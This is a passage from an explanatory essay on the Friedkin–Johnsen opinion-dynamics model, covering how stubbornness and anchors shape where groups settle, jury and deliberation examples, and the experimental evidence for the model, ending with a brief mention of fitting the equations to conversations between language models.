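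Pironti also gives an example with four people. Their starting opinions are 0.20, 0.50, 0.01 and 0.29, and their relative stubbornness is 0.5, 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Without anchors they would agree on 0.22. With slight anchoring they approach 0.30, mostly because of the second person, who has the highest starting opinion and is the most stubborn. That person has 18% of the network influence but 38% of the weight in the limit.

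| Largest stubbornness in the group | Largest final difference between two people | Rounds to come within 5% of the final opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.070 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 0.0038 | 361 |
| 0.001 | 0.00038 | 3,572 |

When stubbornness is this low, people first come close to agreement near 0.22, as they would without anchors. Their opinions then drift slowly together toward 0.30. With a largest stubbornness of 0.01, someone who watched for only twenty rounds would think the discussion was nearly over.

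Whether very slight stubbornness matters therefore depends on how long people talk. In a discussion of fixed length, small enough stubbornness makes no noticeable difference. But if the discussion never ends, even the slightest stubbornness has its full effect on where the group ends up, provided it stays constant. So short experiments could easily miss a level of stubbornness that would matter a great deal in very long reflection.

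### The same four people under three assumptions

Proskurnikov and Tempo use a different group of four, with weights from one of Friedkin and Johnsen's papers, to compare levels of stubbornness. The influence matrix is

| | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.220 | 0.120 | 0.360 | 0.300 |
| Person 2 | 0.147 | 0.215 | 0.344 | 0.294 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
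| Person 4 | 0.090 | 0.178 | 0.446 | 0.286 |

The anchors, which are also the starting opinions, are −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. Person 3 listens to nobody and so stays at 0.6 in every case. Solving the equilibrium equations gives these final opinions:

| Person | Anchor | No anchoring | Stubbornness equal to self-weight | 2 and 3 wholly stubborn, 1 and 4 wholly open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
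| 2 | −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Without anchoring, everyone adopts person 3's view. When each person's stubbornness equals the weight they give themselves, as Friedkin and Johnsen assumed in 1999, the range of opinions shrinks from 2 to about 0.5, but their order stays the same. Person 3 still has most of the influence, with a centrality of about 0.66, compared with about 0.09 for persons 1 and 2 and 0.16 for person 4.

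In the last column, persons 1 and 4 start at opposite extremes and end up almost together. Their order also reverses, with person 1 finishing slightly higher. Their own anchors have no weight here, so their final opinions depend only on how much each of them hears of persons 2 and 3, and person 1 hears relatively more of person 3.

The weights in W are the same in all three cases, so knowing only who listens to whom is not enough to tell whether the group will agree, or whose view will prevail apart from person 3's.

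### When exact clusters form

In the example with two camps, the members of each camp ended with close but not identical opinions. *Opinion Clustering under the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Shrinate and Tripathy, 2025) gives a condition under which some members of a group end up with identical opinions, whatever opinions the group starts with. The condition depends only on who listens to whom and who is stubborn to any degree, not on the size of any weight.

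If a person with no stubbornness hears the stubborn people only through one gatekeeper, that person ends up with the gatekeeper's exact final opinion. This is because a random walk from this person can stop only at someone stubborn, and it has to pass through the gatekeeper to get there. From then on, it is the same as a walk that started at the gatekeeper, so both have the same average result. Everyone who depends on the same gatekeeper forms a cluster with that gatekeeper.

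Shrinate and Tripathy illustrate this with six people, two of them stubborn and four open. Two of the open people hear the stubborn people only through a third open person, and these three form a cluster. The fourth open person hears the stubborn people only through one of those two and joins that person's view. The other stubborn person remains alone. When Shrinate and Tripathy add one link that lets a member of the cluster hear someone else, that member leaves the cluster and settles on a separate opinion.

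The gatekeeper in the cluster of three has no stubbornness, so their influence centrality is zero, even though the other two end up with exactly the gatekeeper's opinion. The gatekeeper still matters because the whole cluster's opinion depends on whom they listen to.

The condition applies only to people with no stubbornness. If everyone keeps even a little attachment to their own anchor, it doesn't predict any exact clusters, though tight groups like the two camps can still exist.

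### When stubbornness increases or reduces polarization

*Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) calls a model polarizing if at least one set of starting opinions ends up more polarized than it began. If W is symmetric, everyone is equally stubborn, and polarization is measured as the sum of squared deviations, the Friedkin–Johnsen model is not polarizing, because no shrinkage factor exceeds 1.

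Disagreement can grow when people are unequally stubborn. Suppose four people have anchors of 0, 0, 0 and 1. One of the people at 0 has no stubbornness and listens only to the person at 1, while the other three are wholly stubborn. The final opinions are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The range is still 1, but the sum of squared deviations from the mean has risen from 0.75 to 1 because the group is now evenly split.

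According to Biondi and colleagues, researchers have often used a simplified version of the model, in which the anchor counts as much as a tie of weight 1, and called it by the same name. That version can't produce polarization, and they say this has caused much confusion about which findings hold for which version. Findings also depend on how polarization is measured, since some papers use distance from a neutral opinion of 0 instead of distance from the group's average. If everyone agrees on an extreme view, polarization is at its maximum when measured from 0 but zero when measured from the average.

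More stubbornness can also reduce polarization. Shirzadi and Zehmakan report this for people whose anchor is neutral, meaning equal to the average anchor. Their polarization index adds the squared differences between people with ties to the squared deviations from the average opinion. Suppose three people stand in a line, with anchors of 0, 1 and −1, and each gives equal weight to their own anchor and to the current opinion of each neighbour. They settle at 0.125, 0.25 and −0.375. If the neutral person becomes completely stubborn, the final opinions are 0, 0.2 and −0.4. The neutral person no longer drifts toward the neighbour whose anchor is 1, and draws that neighbour closer to the middle. The index falls from 0.625 to about 0.587.

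But a neutral anchor isn't enough by itself. Suppose a fully mixed group has anchors of 1, −1 and 0 and stubbornness of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The first person pulls the others upward, and the final opinions are about 0.79, 0.41 and 0.51. If the neutral person becomes completely stubborn, the final opinions are about 0.63, 0.13 and 0, and the sum of squared deviations roughly triples, from 0.07 to 0.22. Disagreement grows because the neutral person no longer moves toward the one-sided view that the group had come fairly close to agreeing on.

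In Shirzadi and Zehmakan's experiments on real and synthetic networks, making people more stubborn increased the index in most randomly generated cases. One exception involved people with extreme views. When a tightly connected community leaned strongly one way, making a member with the opposite view more stubborn sometimes reduced the index, presumably because that member pulled the community's views closer to everyone else's.

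## What the attachment to the starting view represents

The equations so far hold whatever the anchor represents. People might keep returning to their starting view out of habit, because giving it up is unpleasant, because it rests on evidence that still counts, or because something outside the discussion keeps pushing them toward it. These explanations differ in what would weaken the attachment and in whether it gives anyone a reason to trust the final opinions.

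### Inertia

The simplest reading is that the attachment is a psychological resistance to changing one's mind, stronger in some people than in others. Reynolds and Tudisco (2023), in *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks*, describe stubbornness this way and model it as a kind of friction. Friction is a slightly misleading comparison for the standard model, because it slows a sliding box but doesn't pull the box back to where it started. The anchor acts more like a spring, with a pull proportional to the distance from the starting view. This reading therefore requires that people are slow to change their minds and also tend to return toward their starting views after changing them.

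Returning to an initial opinion out of habit doesn't depend on having reasons for it. If Ana learns that her initial opinion rested on a misprint, her habit could stay as strong as before. This inertia can therefore explain why a disagreement lasts, but it isn't a reason to trust the opinions that remain.

The pull can also be nonlinear in distance, as in Reynolds and Tudisco's model. In their simulations, people with moderate opinions behave much as they do in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, while those with extreme opinions are more stubborn.

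### A cost of leaving one's own view

Suppose that people dislike disagreeing with others and also dislike departing from their own starting view. Person i's total discomfort could be

J_i = λ_i Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)² + s_i (x_i − u_i)²

If person i gives no weight to their own current opinion (w_ii = 0), the update rule picks exactly the opinion that minimizes J_i, given what everyone else currently thinks. Setting the derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives

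λ_i Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j) + s_i (x_i − u_i) = 0

The weights λ_i w_ij and s_i add up to 1, so this rearranges to x_i = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j + s_i u_i.

With a positive self-weight, the rule moves the person only a fraction 1 − λ_i w_ii of the way to the minimum. The person acts as if they also disliked leaving their current opinion, which is much closer to real friction. The group still settles on the same opinions as it would if everyone moved straight to their minimum.

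The opinions settle at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can lower their own cost by changing only their own opinion. The group's total cost could still be lower if several people changed their opinions at once. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012) measure this gap in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* with the price of anarchy, the total cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total.

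In their main example, three people stand in a line with anchors of 0, 1/2 and 1. Each person's cost is the squared distance from their own anchor plus the squared distance from each neighbour. At equilibrium the opinions are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the total cost is 3/8. The lowest possible total is 1/3, at opinions of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, so the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the two totals, is 9/8. The equilibrium total is higher because the two people at the ends compromise too little, ignoring the cost that their distance adds for the person in the middle.

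Bindel and colleagues prove that the total cost at equilibrium is never more than 9/8 of the lowest possible total cost in any network where ties are equally strong in both directions, whatever the anchors are. Each pattern of disagreement shrinks by its own factor. At equilibrium this factor is 1/(1 + ℓ), which is k/(k + ℓ) from the previous section with an anchor weight of k = 1. At the lowest total cost it is 1/(1 + 2ℓ), because the total counts each tie once for each person. For each pattern, the ratio of the two costs peaks at 9/8 when ℓ is 1 and approaches 1 when ℓ is very small or very large. The bound also holds if people attach different weights to their own anchors.

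If attention goes only one way, there is no such limit. Suppose 100 followers with anchors of 0 all listen to one leader, whose anchor is 1 and who listens to nobody. Each follower settles at 1/2, at a cost of 1/2, so the total is 50. If the leader moved to 0, the total would be 1. If the leader instead listens to just one follower, the leader settles at 2/3 and the followers at 1/3, and the total falls to about 22.

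Later work varies the costs. In *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation*, Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2017) study people who compromise with only a few neighbours, and find that the inefficiency depends strongly on the number of neighbours. In *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2025) extend the bounds to opinions on several connected topics. They also prove that for any reasonable penalty on disagreement, the worst network has a price of anarchy of at least 2/(e ln 2), or about 1.06.

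All of these totals require one person's discomfort to be comparable with another's. Multiplying J_i by ten wouldn't change what person i does, but it would change the total. For the same reason, the 9/8 bound applies to the sum of the J_i only if λ_i w_ij = λ_j w_ji for every pair, so that a disagreement between i and j adds the same amount to J_i and J_j.

If the cost interpretation is right, rewarding people for agreement should make them less stubborn. The fact that the update minimizes J_i doesn't support this interpretation, because any weighted average minimizes some sum of squares. The costs also don't measure whether an opinion is true. If one person starts with a correct moral belief that irritates everyone else, minimizing the total cost moves that person further from the belief than the equilibrium does.

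### Evidence that still counts

The anchor could instead be a person's own evidence about some fact. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025), for example, models everyone's initial opinion as a noisy estimate of the same true value.

Let person i's private estimate u_i have a normally distributed error with precision p_i, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Suppose person i treats every other person's opinion x_j as a further independent estimate, with precision q_ij, and knows nothing else about the true value. The most probable value is then the one that minimizes

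p_i (x − u_i)² + Σ_j q_ij (x − x_j)²

and it equals

x_i = (p_i u_i + Σ_j q_ij x_j) / (p_i + Σ_j q_ij)

This is the Friedkin–Johnsen update without self-weight. Stubbornness, s_i, is the private estimate's share of the total precision, and λ_i w_ij is the share of person j's opinion. The minimized expression is a constant multiple of J_i, so a person who weighs evidence and a person who dislikes disagreement can follow the same rule.

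On this reading, stubbornness has a correct value. Someone with one private estimate who hears four equally good ones should have a stubbornness of 0.2. But this is right only once. Suppose five such people all hear one another:

| Private estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 34 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 40 | 36 | 36.7 |
| 30 | 40 | 38 | 38.3 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 100 | 40 | 52 | 50.0 |

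After one round, everyone holds the average of all five estimates, which is the best answer available, and they should stop. But in the second round, the rule treats the four other reports of 40 as four new pieces of evidence and adds each person's private estimate again. That estimate already makes up a fifth of each report, so its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.36, and the group no longer agrees. At equilibrium, its weight is 1/3 and each of the other estimates has a weight of 1/6. The expected squared error is then about 11% higher than after the first round.

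The rule double counts evidence in two ways. A person's own evidence comes back to them through the people they influenced, and several neighbours may be passing on the same evidence from someone else. If Ben and Carla both got their view from Dan, hearing both of them isn't much better than hearing Dan.

People who kept track of where each opinion came from would avoid this. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, note that models of learning, Bayesian or not, typically end in consensus when everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly. So if the anchors are evidence about one shared fact, lasting disagreement suggests that people have miscounted the evidence or couldn't fully share it. Adding a private contribution at every step would make more sense if it contained new information each time, but the Friedkin–Johnsen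 anchor reuses the same signal. In *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022), by contrast, people receive a new signal in each period and combine their conclusions with their neighbours' views.

The equilibrium weighs the evidence correctly in one case, when people are estimating different but related things. Suppose two neighbours each want to know how much water their own garden needs. Their measurements are 10 and 20, each with an error variance of 1, and before measuring they expect the true needs to differ by an amount with mean 0 and variance 1. Each should hold the average of their own measurement and the other's final opinion, which gives 13.3 and 16.7. These values are both the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium and the exact Bayesian answer. The weight on the neighbour reflects how similar the gardens are rather than how reliable the neighbour is, so no evidence is counted twice.

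The same holds for larger groups with mutual ties. Bindel and colleagues show that the equilibrium then minimizes a single sum that counts each pair's disagreement once. A Bayesian with these expectations would minimize the same sum. So for opinions about values, it matters whether people are all asking what is good, or each asking what would be good for them. Lasting disagreement could be entirely reasonable in the second case.

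### A lasting source, or the group's past

Friedkin and Johnsen saw the anchor as a lasting influence, such as the farm of the farmer who opposes the water tax. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe the anchors as a store of information about the group's history, but add that an anchor could also come from media or another outside source and differ from the person's initial opinion.

Several sources can combine into one anchor. If Ana gives a weight of 0.15 to a newspaper whose position is 20 and 0.05 to one whose position is 80, she behaves exactly like someone with a stubbornness of 0.2 and an anchor of 35. Neither newspaper's position is 35, and Ana may never have held that position herself.

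If this reading is right, the attachment lasts only as long as its source. If the farmer sells her farm or Ana cancels her subscriptions, the attachment should disappear. If one of Ana's newspapers changes its position, her anchor should move with it. Whether the attachment brings anyone closer to the truth depends on the source.

*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes anchoring as the ongoing effect of outside factors that influenced the group in the past. But a past event can affect people now only through something that persists. That could be a habit, a memory that serves as evidence, or an interest such as the farm. The group's history therefore explains where the anchor came from, but not why it still matters.

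### Other ways to resist agreement

Weight on one's current opinion is the easiest thing to mistake for an anchor. For Ana and Ben without anchors, it only delayed agreement and changed where they met. With an anchor, self-weight also makes the anchor stronger. Solving the equilibrium equation for x_i shows that person i ends up where someone with no self-weight and a stubbornness of

s_i / (1 − λ_i w_ii)

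would end up, if both divide their attention among the others in the same proportions. With s_i = 0.2, self-weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 give effective values of 0.2, 0.33 and 0.71. With s_i = 0, the result is 0 for any self-weight below 1.

Biondi and colleagues note that some published versions of the model leave out self-weight. Because of the conversion above, final opinions alone can't show which version is right. Watching someone after they leave the group is more informative, since only an anchor would pull them back toward their starting view.

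Bounded confidence and repulsion differ from anchoring in how people respond to distant views. Suppose Ana's opinion is 40 and Ben's moves from 60 to 90. If Ana is anchored but still listens to Ben, her next opinion is higher than if he had stayed at 60. Under bounded confidence, 90 may be too far from her own opinion for Ben to influence her any longer. Under repulsion, she might move away from him, down to 35. Repulsion can push opinions outside the range in which they started, which anchored averaging never does. Bounded confidence tends to produce clusters whose members agree exactly, whereas anchored people usually all end up with different opinions.

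### What people think and what they say

Many computer scientists describe the model in terms of private and expressed opinions. Shirzadi and colleagues call the anchor a fixed private opinion and x_i the opinion a person expresses, and *Countering Election Sway* (2025) attributes changes in the expressed opinion to peer pressure. Taken literally, this means that nobody ever changes their mind, and the equilibrium describes only what people will say.

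Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, separate the two. Each person's private opinion follows the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, except that people hear only what others express. The expressed opinion is

φ_i × (private opinion) + (1 − φ_i) × (average opinion that neighbours last expressed)

where φ_i, between 0 and 1, is the person's resilience to pressure. If everyone's resilience is 1, people say what they think and the model reduces to Friedkin–Johnsen. If everyone can influence everyone else and all have some stubbornness and are neither fully resilient nor fully compliant, then for almost all parameter values everyone ends up saying something different from what they think.

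In real groups, some people change their private attitudes to match the group, while others keep them and still go along with it. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) describes a study by Prentice and Miller of students who misjudged how comfortable others were with heavy drinking on campus. Over the term, men tended to bring their private attitudes into line with the drinking culture, while women mostly kept theirs but continued to take part. A model with only one opinion per person could not represent this difference.

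### A juror who changes her vote

Suppose a juror initially thinks the defendant is innocent. The other eleven jurors change her mind and she votes guilty, but at home she thinks the defendant is innocent again. On a scale from 0 for innocent to 1 for guilty, let her anchor be 0 and her stubbornness 0.5. In the jury room, she has no self-weight and the others stay at 1, so her opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model is 0.5. At home, with nobody else to listen to, her opinion moves to 0.25, then 0.125, and continues toward 0.

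In Ye and colleagues' model, a person with a resilience of 0.2 still privately holds an opinion of 0.5 but expresses 0.9 under pressure to conform. Once the pressure ends, her expressed opinion drops immediately to 0.5 because she no longer conforms, then falls gradually because of her attachment to her starting view.

The evidence reading fits this case badly. If the other jurors' opinions were evidence of guilt in the jury room, they are still evidence when she gets home. Learning that all eleven had simply followed a confident foreman would give her a reason to discount them, but being alone does not. The model's prediction that an isolated person returns all the way to the anchor is therefore hard to defend as reasoning about a shared fact.

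In Life of the Law's *How To Bully a Jury*, a former juror recalls that the others intimidated her, a teenage girl at the time, and that she voted guilty to avoid a hung jury while still believing the evidence was too thin. The cost reading fits her vote better than her belief, because people can decide how to vote to avoid a conflict but can't simply decide what to believe. *Pivotal voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) examines how the risk of deadlock may sway people to vote against their own conclusions. J_i leaves out this cost of failing to reach a decision.

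Either habit or an outside source could explain a gradual return to the starting view. For example, a juror whose distrust of the police comes from life in her neighbourhood goes back there after the trial. If she moved away, we would expect a weaker return if the source explanation is right, but no difference if habit is the cause.

Private dissent on juries seems to be common. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) analysed questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors in felony cases in four American courts. More than a third said that, as a one-person jury, they would have voted against their jury's decision. But some may have reported the view they held before deliberation, so the figure doesn't show how many had changed their minds and then changed back. About 20% said they began leaning toward one side only during deliberation, which is another problem for the standard model because they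 had no clear opinion beforehand to serve as an anchor.

In some juries, people may become attached to a new opinion rather than their initial one. In the model that best fits the jury data in *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data* (Burghardt, Rand and Girvan, 2019), jurors influence one another and become increasingly likely to stick to their opinion. If jurors become attached to whatever opinion they currently hold, someone who changes sides early could end up as firm as anyone else.

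Two secret ballots, one just before the public vote and one a few weeks later, would help separate these explanations. If the juror chose not guilty on both, she had only gone along with the others in public. If she chose guilty and then not guilty, something made her return to her original view, and further questions could show whether it was habit, a source at home or new doubts about the other jurors' reasons. If she chose guilty both times, the discussion had a lasting effect on her, which a fixed anchor at her original view cannot explain.

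## What experiments show about anchoring

Experiments with small groups suggest that the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts people's opinions at the end of a discussion fairly well. There is much less evidence that a fixed anchor keeps those opinions apart, because slow movement or a different rule for combining opinions could produce the same final opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo noted in 2017 that researchers had analysed few models of social processes rigorously and paid even less attention to testing them. Friedkin and his co-authors have run most of the tests of this model.

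### Predicting where small groups settle

Friedkin and Johnsen adapted a standard design from social psychology. People write down an opinion in private, discuss the issue in a group of two to four until their opinions settle, and then record a final opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen added a question at the end about how much each of the others had influenced the person's opinion. The answers supply the influence matrix, W, and each person's stubbornness, which the model sets equal to the weight the person gives their own opinion.

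Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Assessing the Model*, a chapter of their book *Social Influence Network Theory*, compare the model with a simple alternative in which everyone converges to the average of the group's initial opinions. They also find the susceptibilities that best fit the opinions and check whether these correspond to the self-weights people reported. The averaging model fails whenever a group doesn't agree, or agrees on the view of its most influential member, so outperforming it is not specific evidence for anchors.

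*A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) reports a later experiment that followed groups for much longer. It put 120 undergraduates into 30 groups of four, and each group discussed 15 "choice dilemmas" in random order. A choice dilemma asks how confident of success, from 0 to 100, someone should be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. The initial opinions in a group were typically 50 points apart, and a typical discussion lasted 11 minutes. Each person then divided 100 units among the four members, including themselves, to show "your appraisal of the relative influence of each group member's opinion on yours" (wording from Bullo, 2018, *On the Dynamics of Opinions and Influence Systems*).

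Without any fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual final opinions was 0.87, where 1 would mean that they lie exactly on a straight line. The correlation between predicted and actual changes of opinion was 0.81. The second is the better test, because people who barely move end up close to where they started, which raises the first correlation for any model that begins from their initial opinions. Neither correlation measures whether the predictions have the right scale, so the correlation for changes would have been 1 even if everyone had moved exactly twice as far as predicted.

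Another result suggests that the scale was indeed off. Friedkin and colleagues also predicted final opinions from the model's prediction and the person's initial opinion together. If the model had given the initial opinion the right weight, adding it again should have made no difference. Its coefficient was −0.28, and the coefficient of the model's prediction was 1.16. If a person's own initial opinion makes up 70% of the model's prediction, the combined formula reduces its share of the total weight on the group's initial opinions to about 60%. So people seem to have moved further from their initial opinions than the model predicted.

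A likely reason is that the model counts self-weight twice, once as weight on the current opinion and once as stubbornness. If Ana says that half of the influence on her opinion was her own, the model sets both to 0.5. At equilibrium her opinion is then two thirds anchor and one third other people's final opinions, although she presumably meant an even split.

Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, applied the same method to opinions with several parts. In one task, 80 people in 23 groups planned the food for a voyage from California to Hawaii by choosing the percentages of carbohydrate (45–65), protein (10–35) and fat (20–35). The correlation between predictions and answers was 0.98 for final opinions and 0.83 for changes in opinion. The 0.98 partly reflects the allowed ranges. Because carbohydrate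 had to be at least 45% and the other two at most 35%, even a prediction that gave everybody the same diet would correlate strongly with the answers.

Eight of the 80 people ended up outside the range of their group's initial opinions on at least one nutrient. No averaging model allows this, with or without anchors. Perhaps someone raised a point that nobody had thought of before.

Seventeen of the 23 groups reached a consensus, which is also hard to explain with the model. It predicts exact agreement only if everyone with any stubbornness has the same anchor, and here anyone who gave themselves even one of the 100 units counts as stubborn. The predicted differences may have been small, and the instructions told people the goal was to reach an agreement, so they may have dropped differences they didn't care about. If so, something other than anchored averaging settled the last part of the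 discussion.

### Problems with a right answer

Another task in the 2019 study had a correct answer. The 104 participants had to divide $10 million among three kinds of work on a device, given a formula for the device's performance and limits on each share. About 35% of the participants started with a wrong answer. Of the 30 groups, 27 reached a consensus, all on the correct solution.

Averaging with fixed, positive stubbornness can't produce this. If a correct and an incorrect answer both keep some weight, the result lies between them and is wrong. At most 12 of the 36 people who started out wrong can have been in the three groups that didn't agree, so at least 24 gave up their initial answer completely. The model can describe this only by setting their stubbornness to zero. That is reasonable if they saw why the other answer was right, but then the demonstration, rather than the model,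 explains why their stubbornness was low.

Friedkin and Bullo (2017) studied problems of this kind in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*. In one sample problem, which Bullo reproduces, two medical teams work independently on a cure. Team A must solve two problems, with chances of success of 0.60 and 0.45, and team B must solve three, with chances of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. If the problems are independent, the chance of a cure is 1 − (1 − 0.27)(1 − 0.646), or about 0.74. Friedkin and Bullo argue that the model substantially clarifies how groups arrive at the truth. Medina (2017) writes in *The Dynamics of Opinion*, the university's account of the study, that a group's influence system determines whether discussion spreads a true position or a false one.

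The model can explain how a correct answer spreads once somebody has it. If one member has worked out 0.74 and holds to it while the others give up their own answers, the group ends at 0.74. But by the same arithmetic, the group would end at 0.27 if its most stubborn member had forgotten about team B. And if all four members start below 0.74, averaging can never bring them to it, though a group that reasons together might get there.

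Stubbornness also changed over the 15 choice dilemmas. People whose initial opinions had carried more weight on earlier issues gave themselves more weight on the next one, and this association grew stronger over the sequence. After ten issues, someone with an average influence centrality of 0.35 would be expected to report a self-weight about 0.14 higher than someone with 0.25. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo conclude that success makes people more confident and assertive. But stable differences between people could explain part of the pattern, because influence was calculated from the same self-reports. An average over ten issues also measures a lasting trait more reliably than an average over two, so it would predict self-weight better even if nobody had changed.

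### What self-reported weights can prove

People report their weights after giving their final opinions, so the weights may partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict. Someone who notices that her opinion barely moved during a discussion will probably say that she gave herself most of the weight, and the model will then predict that she barely moved.

The test still provides some evidence, since a person's predicted opinion also depends on weights that the other members reported. But the correlation of 0.81 is weaker evidence than it would be if people had stated their weights beforehand. The choice-dilemma study also reports a correlation of 0.92 for a second way of predicting changes, which uses the group's actual final opinions, including the person's own. This higher correlation doesn't add support for the model, because the prediction already includes part of the answer.

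Fitting the weights to the opinions would be a worse test. In a group of four, each member has three free weights, since the fourth follows from the other three. The fit would therefore have 12 free weights to explain four final opinions, so when one set of weights reproduces the outcome, many others usually do too. A more convincing test would use the weights people report in one discussion to predict the final opinions in the next. The model would probably fit less well in that test, because self-weights drifted over the 15 issues.

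### An anchor or slow movement

Even perfectly measured weights on others wouldn't show that people have anchors. After one round of plain averaging, Ana and Ben were at 38 and 68. They would also settle there if they had no self-weight and stubbornness of 0.625 and 0.714, respectively. The two explanations differ only in what would happen if the discussion continued. In Friedkin's experiments, groups stopped when they reported that their opinions had settled. This is some evidence against unfinished averaging, but people also stop because they are bored or see no prospect of agreeing.

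Studies of advice-taking isolate one person's influence on another. Participants estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate and may then revise their own. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and others have found that people usually move less than halfway toward the other person's estimate. This is independent evidence that people give extra weight to their own view, and it comes from observed revisions rather than from people's own accounts of what influenced them.

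Partial movement at the first revision isn't evidence for a fixed anchor, because a person's current opinion and anchor are still the same number. The total weight on that number is s_i + λ_i w_ii. If someone moves 30% of the way toward others' opinions, this total is 0.7. That could come from a stubbornness of 0.7 with no self-weight, a self-weight of 0.7 with no stubbornness, or a stubbornness of 0.4 with a self-weight of 0.5.

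A second adviser would help to separate anchoring from self-weight. Suppose a person's estimate is 0, the first adviser says 100 and the person moves to 30. Then a new adviser, just as reliable and independent of the first, also says 100. In the standard model, someone with only an anchor stays at 30, because the new adviser replaces the first and the anchor still has 70% of the weight. Someone with only self-weight moves from 30 to 51. A person who treats the advisers as two pieces of evidence, each worth three sevenths of their own estimate, should move to about 46, so staying at 30 would be strange for anyone who wants the right answer.

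How much weight people give advice also depends on who offers it and how confidently. Moussaid, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, say that models borrowed from physics lack systematic empirical validation. They report two controlled experiments in which people could revise their answers to factual questions after seeing another person's answer and confidence. In the model they derived from the results, a group's opinions tend to gather around a highly confident individual or around a cluster of less confident people who agree. A fixed W can represent this effect of confidence only if confidence never changes.

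### Medians instead of averages

Under any averaging rule, a distant opinion moves a person more than a near one with the same weight. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Continuous-Time Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics*, consider this unrealistic. They favour a rule by Mei and colleagues in which people move to the weighted median of the opinions they hear, which is an opinion with at most half of the weight below it and at most half above.

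Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.4 to her own opinion of 20, 0.35 to Ben's opinion of 30 and 0.25 to Carla's opinion of 50. The weighted average is 31 and the weighted median is 30. If Carla's opinion changes to 100, the average rises to 43.5, but the median stays at 30.

The median rule can produce both lasting disagreement and exact agreement without any anchors. If a camp starts out in agreement and every member gives more than half of their weight to people inside it, its opinion never moves. A single weak link between two such camps has no effect, whereas under French–DeGroot averaging it would merge them. The rule is therefore a serious alternative explanation of why people who listen to one another keep disagreeing, and it accounts more easily than the Friedkin–Johnsen model for the 17 groups that agreed exactly about their diet.

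Under the original median rule, people can only adopt an opinion that somebody already holds, so the rule has trouble explaining compromise. In one of Friedkin and Johnsen's groups of four, for example, two people settled on 60, although nobody had started there. In Han and colleagues' version, opinions drift gradually toward the median, so people can hold intermediate opinions.

Han and colleagues report that in empirical tests the median rule has predicted people's shifts of opinion more accurately than averaging. If so, averaging may be the wrong model of how people combine others' opinions, but people could still have anchors. For example, someone could give 20% of the weight to an initial view and the rest to the median of what others think. Adding inertia to the median rule doesn't show whether people have anchors either, because moving only partway to the median in each round slows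 people down without changing the opinions at which the group can settle. To test for an anchor, a study has to compare each rule with and without a fixed initial view, and follow people over enough rounds to distinguish anchoring from inertia.

### Whether opinions go back

The model's most distinctive prediction is that people return toward their anchors once others stop influencing them. Follow-up studies of persuasion can test this, and one of the best-known results goes against it. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla report a randomized trial in which canvassers in South Florida talked with voters at their doors for about ten minutes and encouraged them to take others' perspectives. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still present three months later.

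How strongly this counts against the model depends on how long a round lasts, which the model doesn't specify. In the choice-dilemma study, people gave themselves 64 of the 100 units on average. If their stubbornness when alone were 0.64, each round would remove 64% of the remaining change in opinion, leaving less than 1% after five rounds. An effect could then last three months only if each round took weeks. With a stubbornness of 0.01 and one round a week, 88% of the change would remain after three months. But in a group where everyone hears everyone equally, a stubbornness of 0.01 preserves only 1% of the original disagreement. So an anchor weak enough to let persuasion last can't explain much lasting disagreement, unless opposing camps rarely hear each other.

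Deliberative polls offer a similar test with longer discussions. A sample of citizens answers a questionnaire before and after discussing an issue with one another and with experts for a day or more. Some polls contact the participants again months later. The results are as hard to interpret as the juror's change of mind, because people whose opinions have moved back may have forgotten the arguments, and those whose opinions have not may still be talking to others they met at the event. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a control group, several follow-ups and a record of whom the participants talked to in between.

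The canvassing trial concerned a moral attitude, but the laboratory groups discussed acceptable risks, diets and probabilities, usually for a few minutes and with nothing at stake. None of these studies had people think for months about what matters most to them, so we can't assume that people would be equally stubborn when reflecting on their ultimate values. They might hold on to their deepest values more tightly than to an estimate, or they might find good arguments about those values harder to forget.

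### Groups of language models

Researchers have recently fitted the same equations to conversations between language models, where they can set the initial opinions and record every message. The results show how the equations can fail when they use the wrong anchor, but they are not evidence about people.

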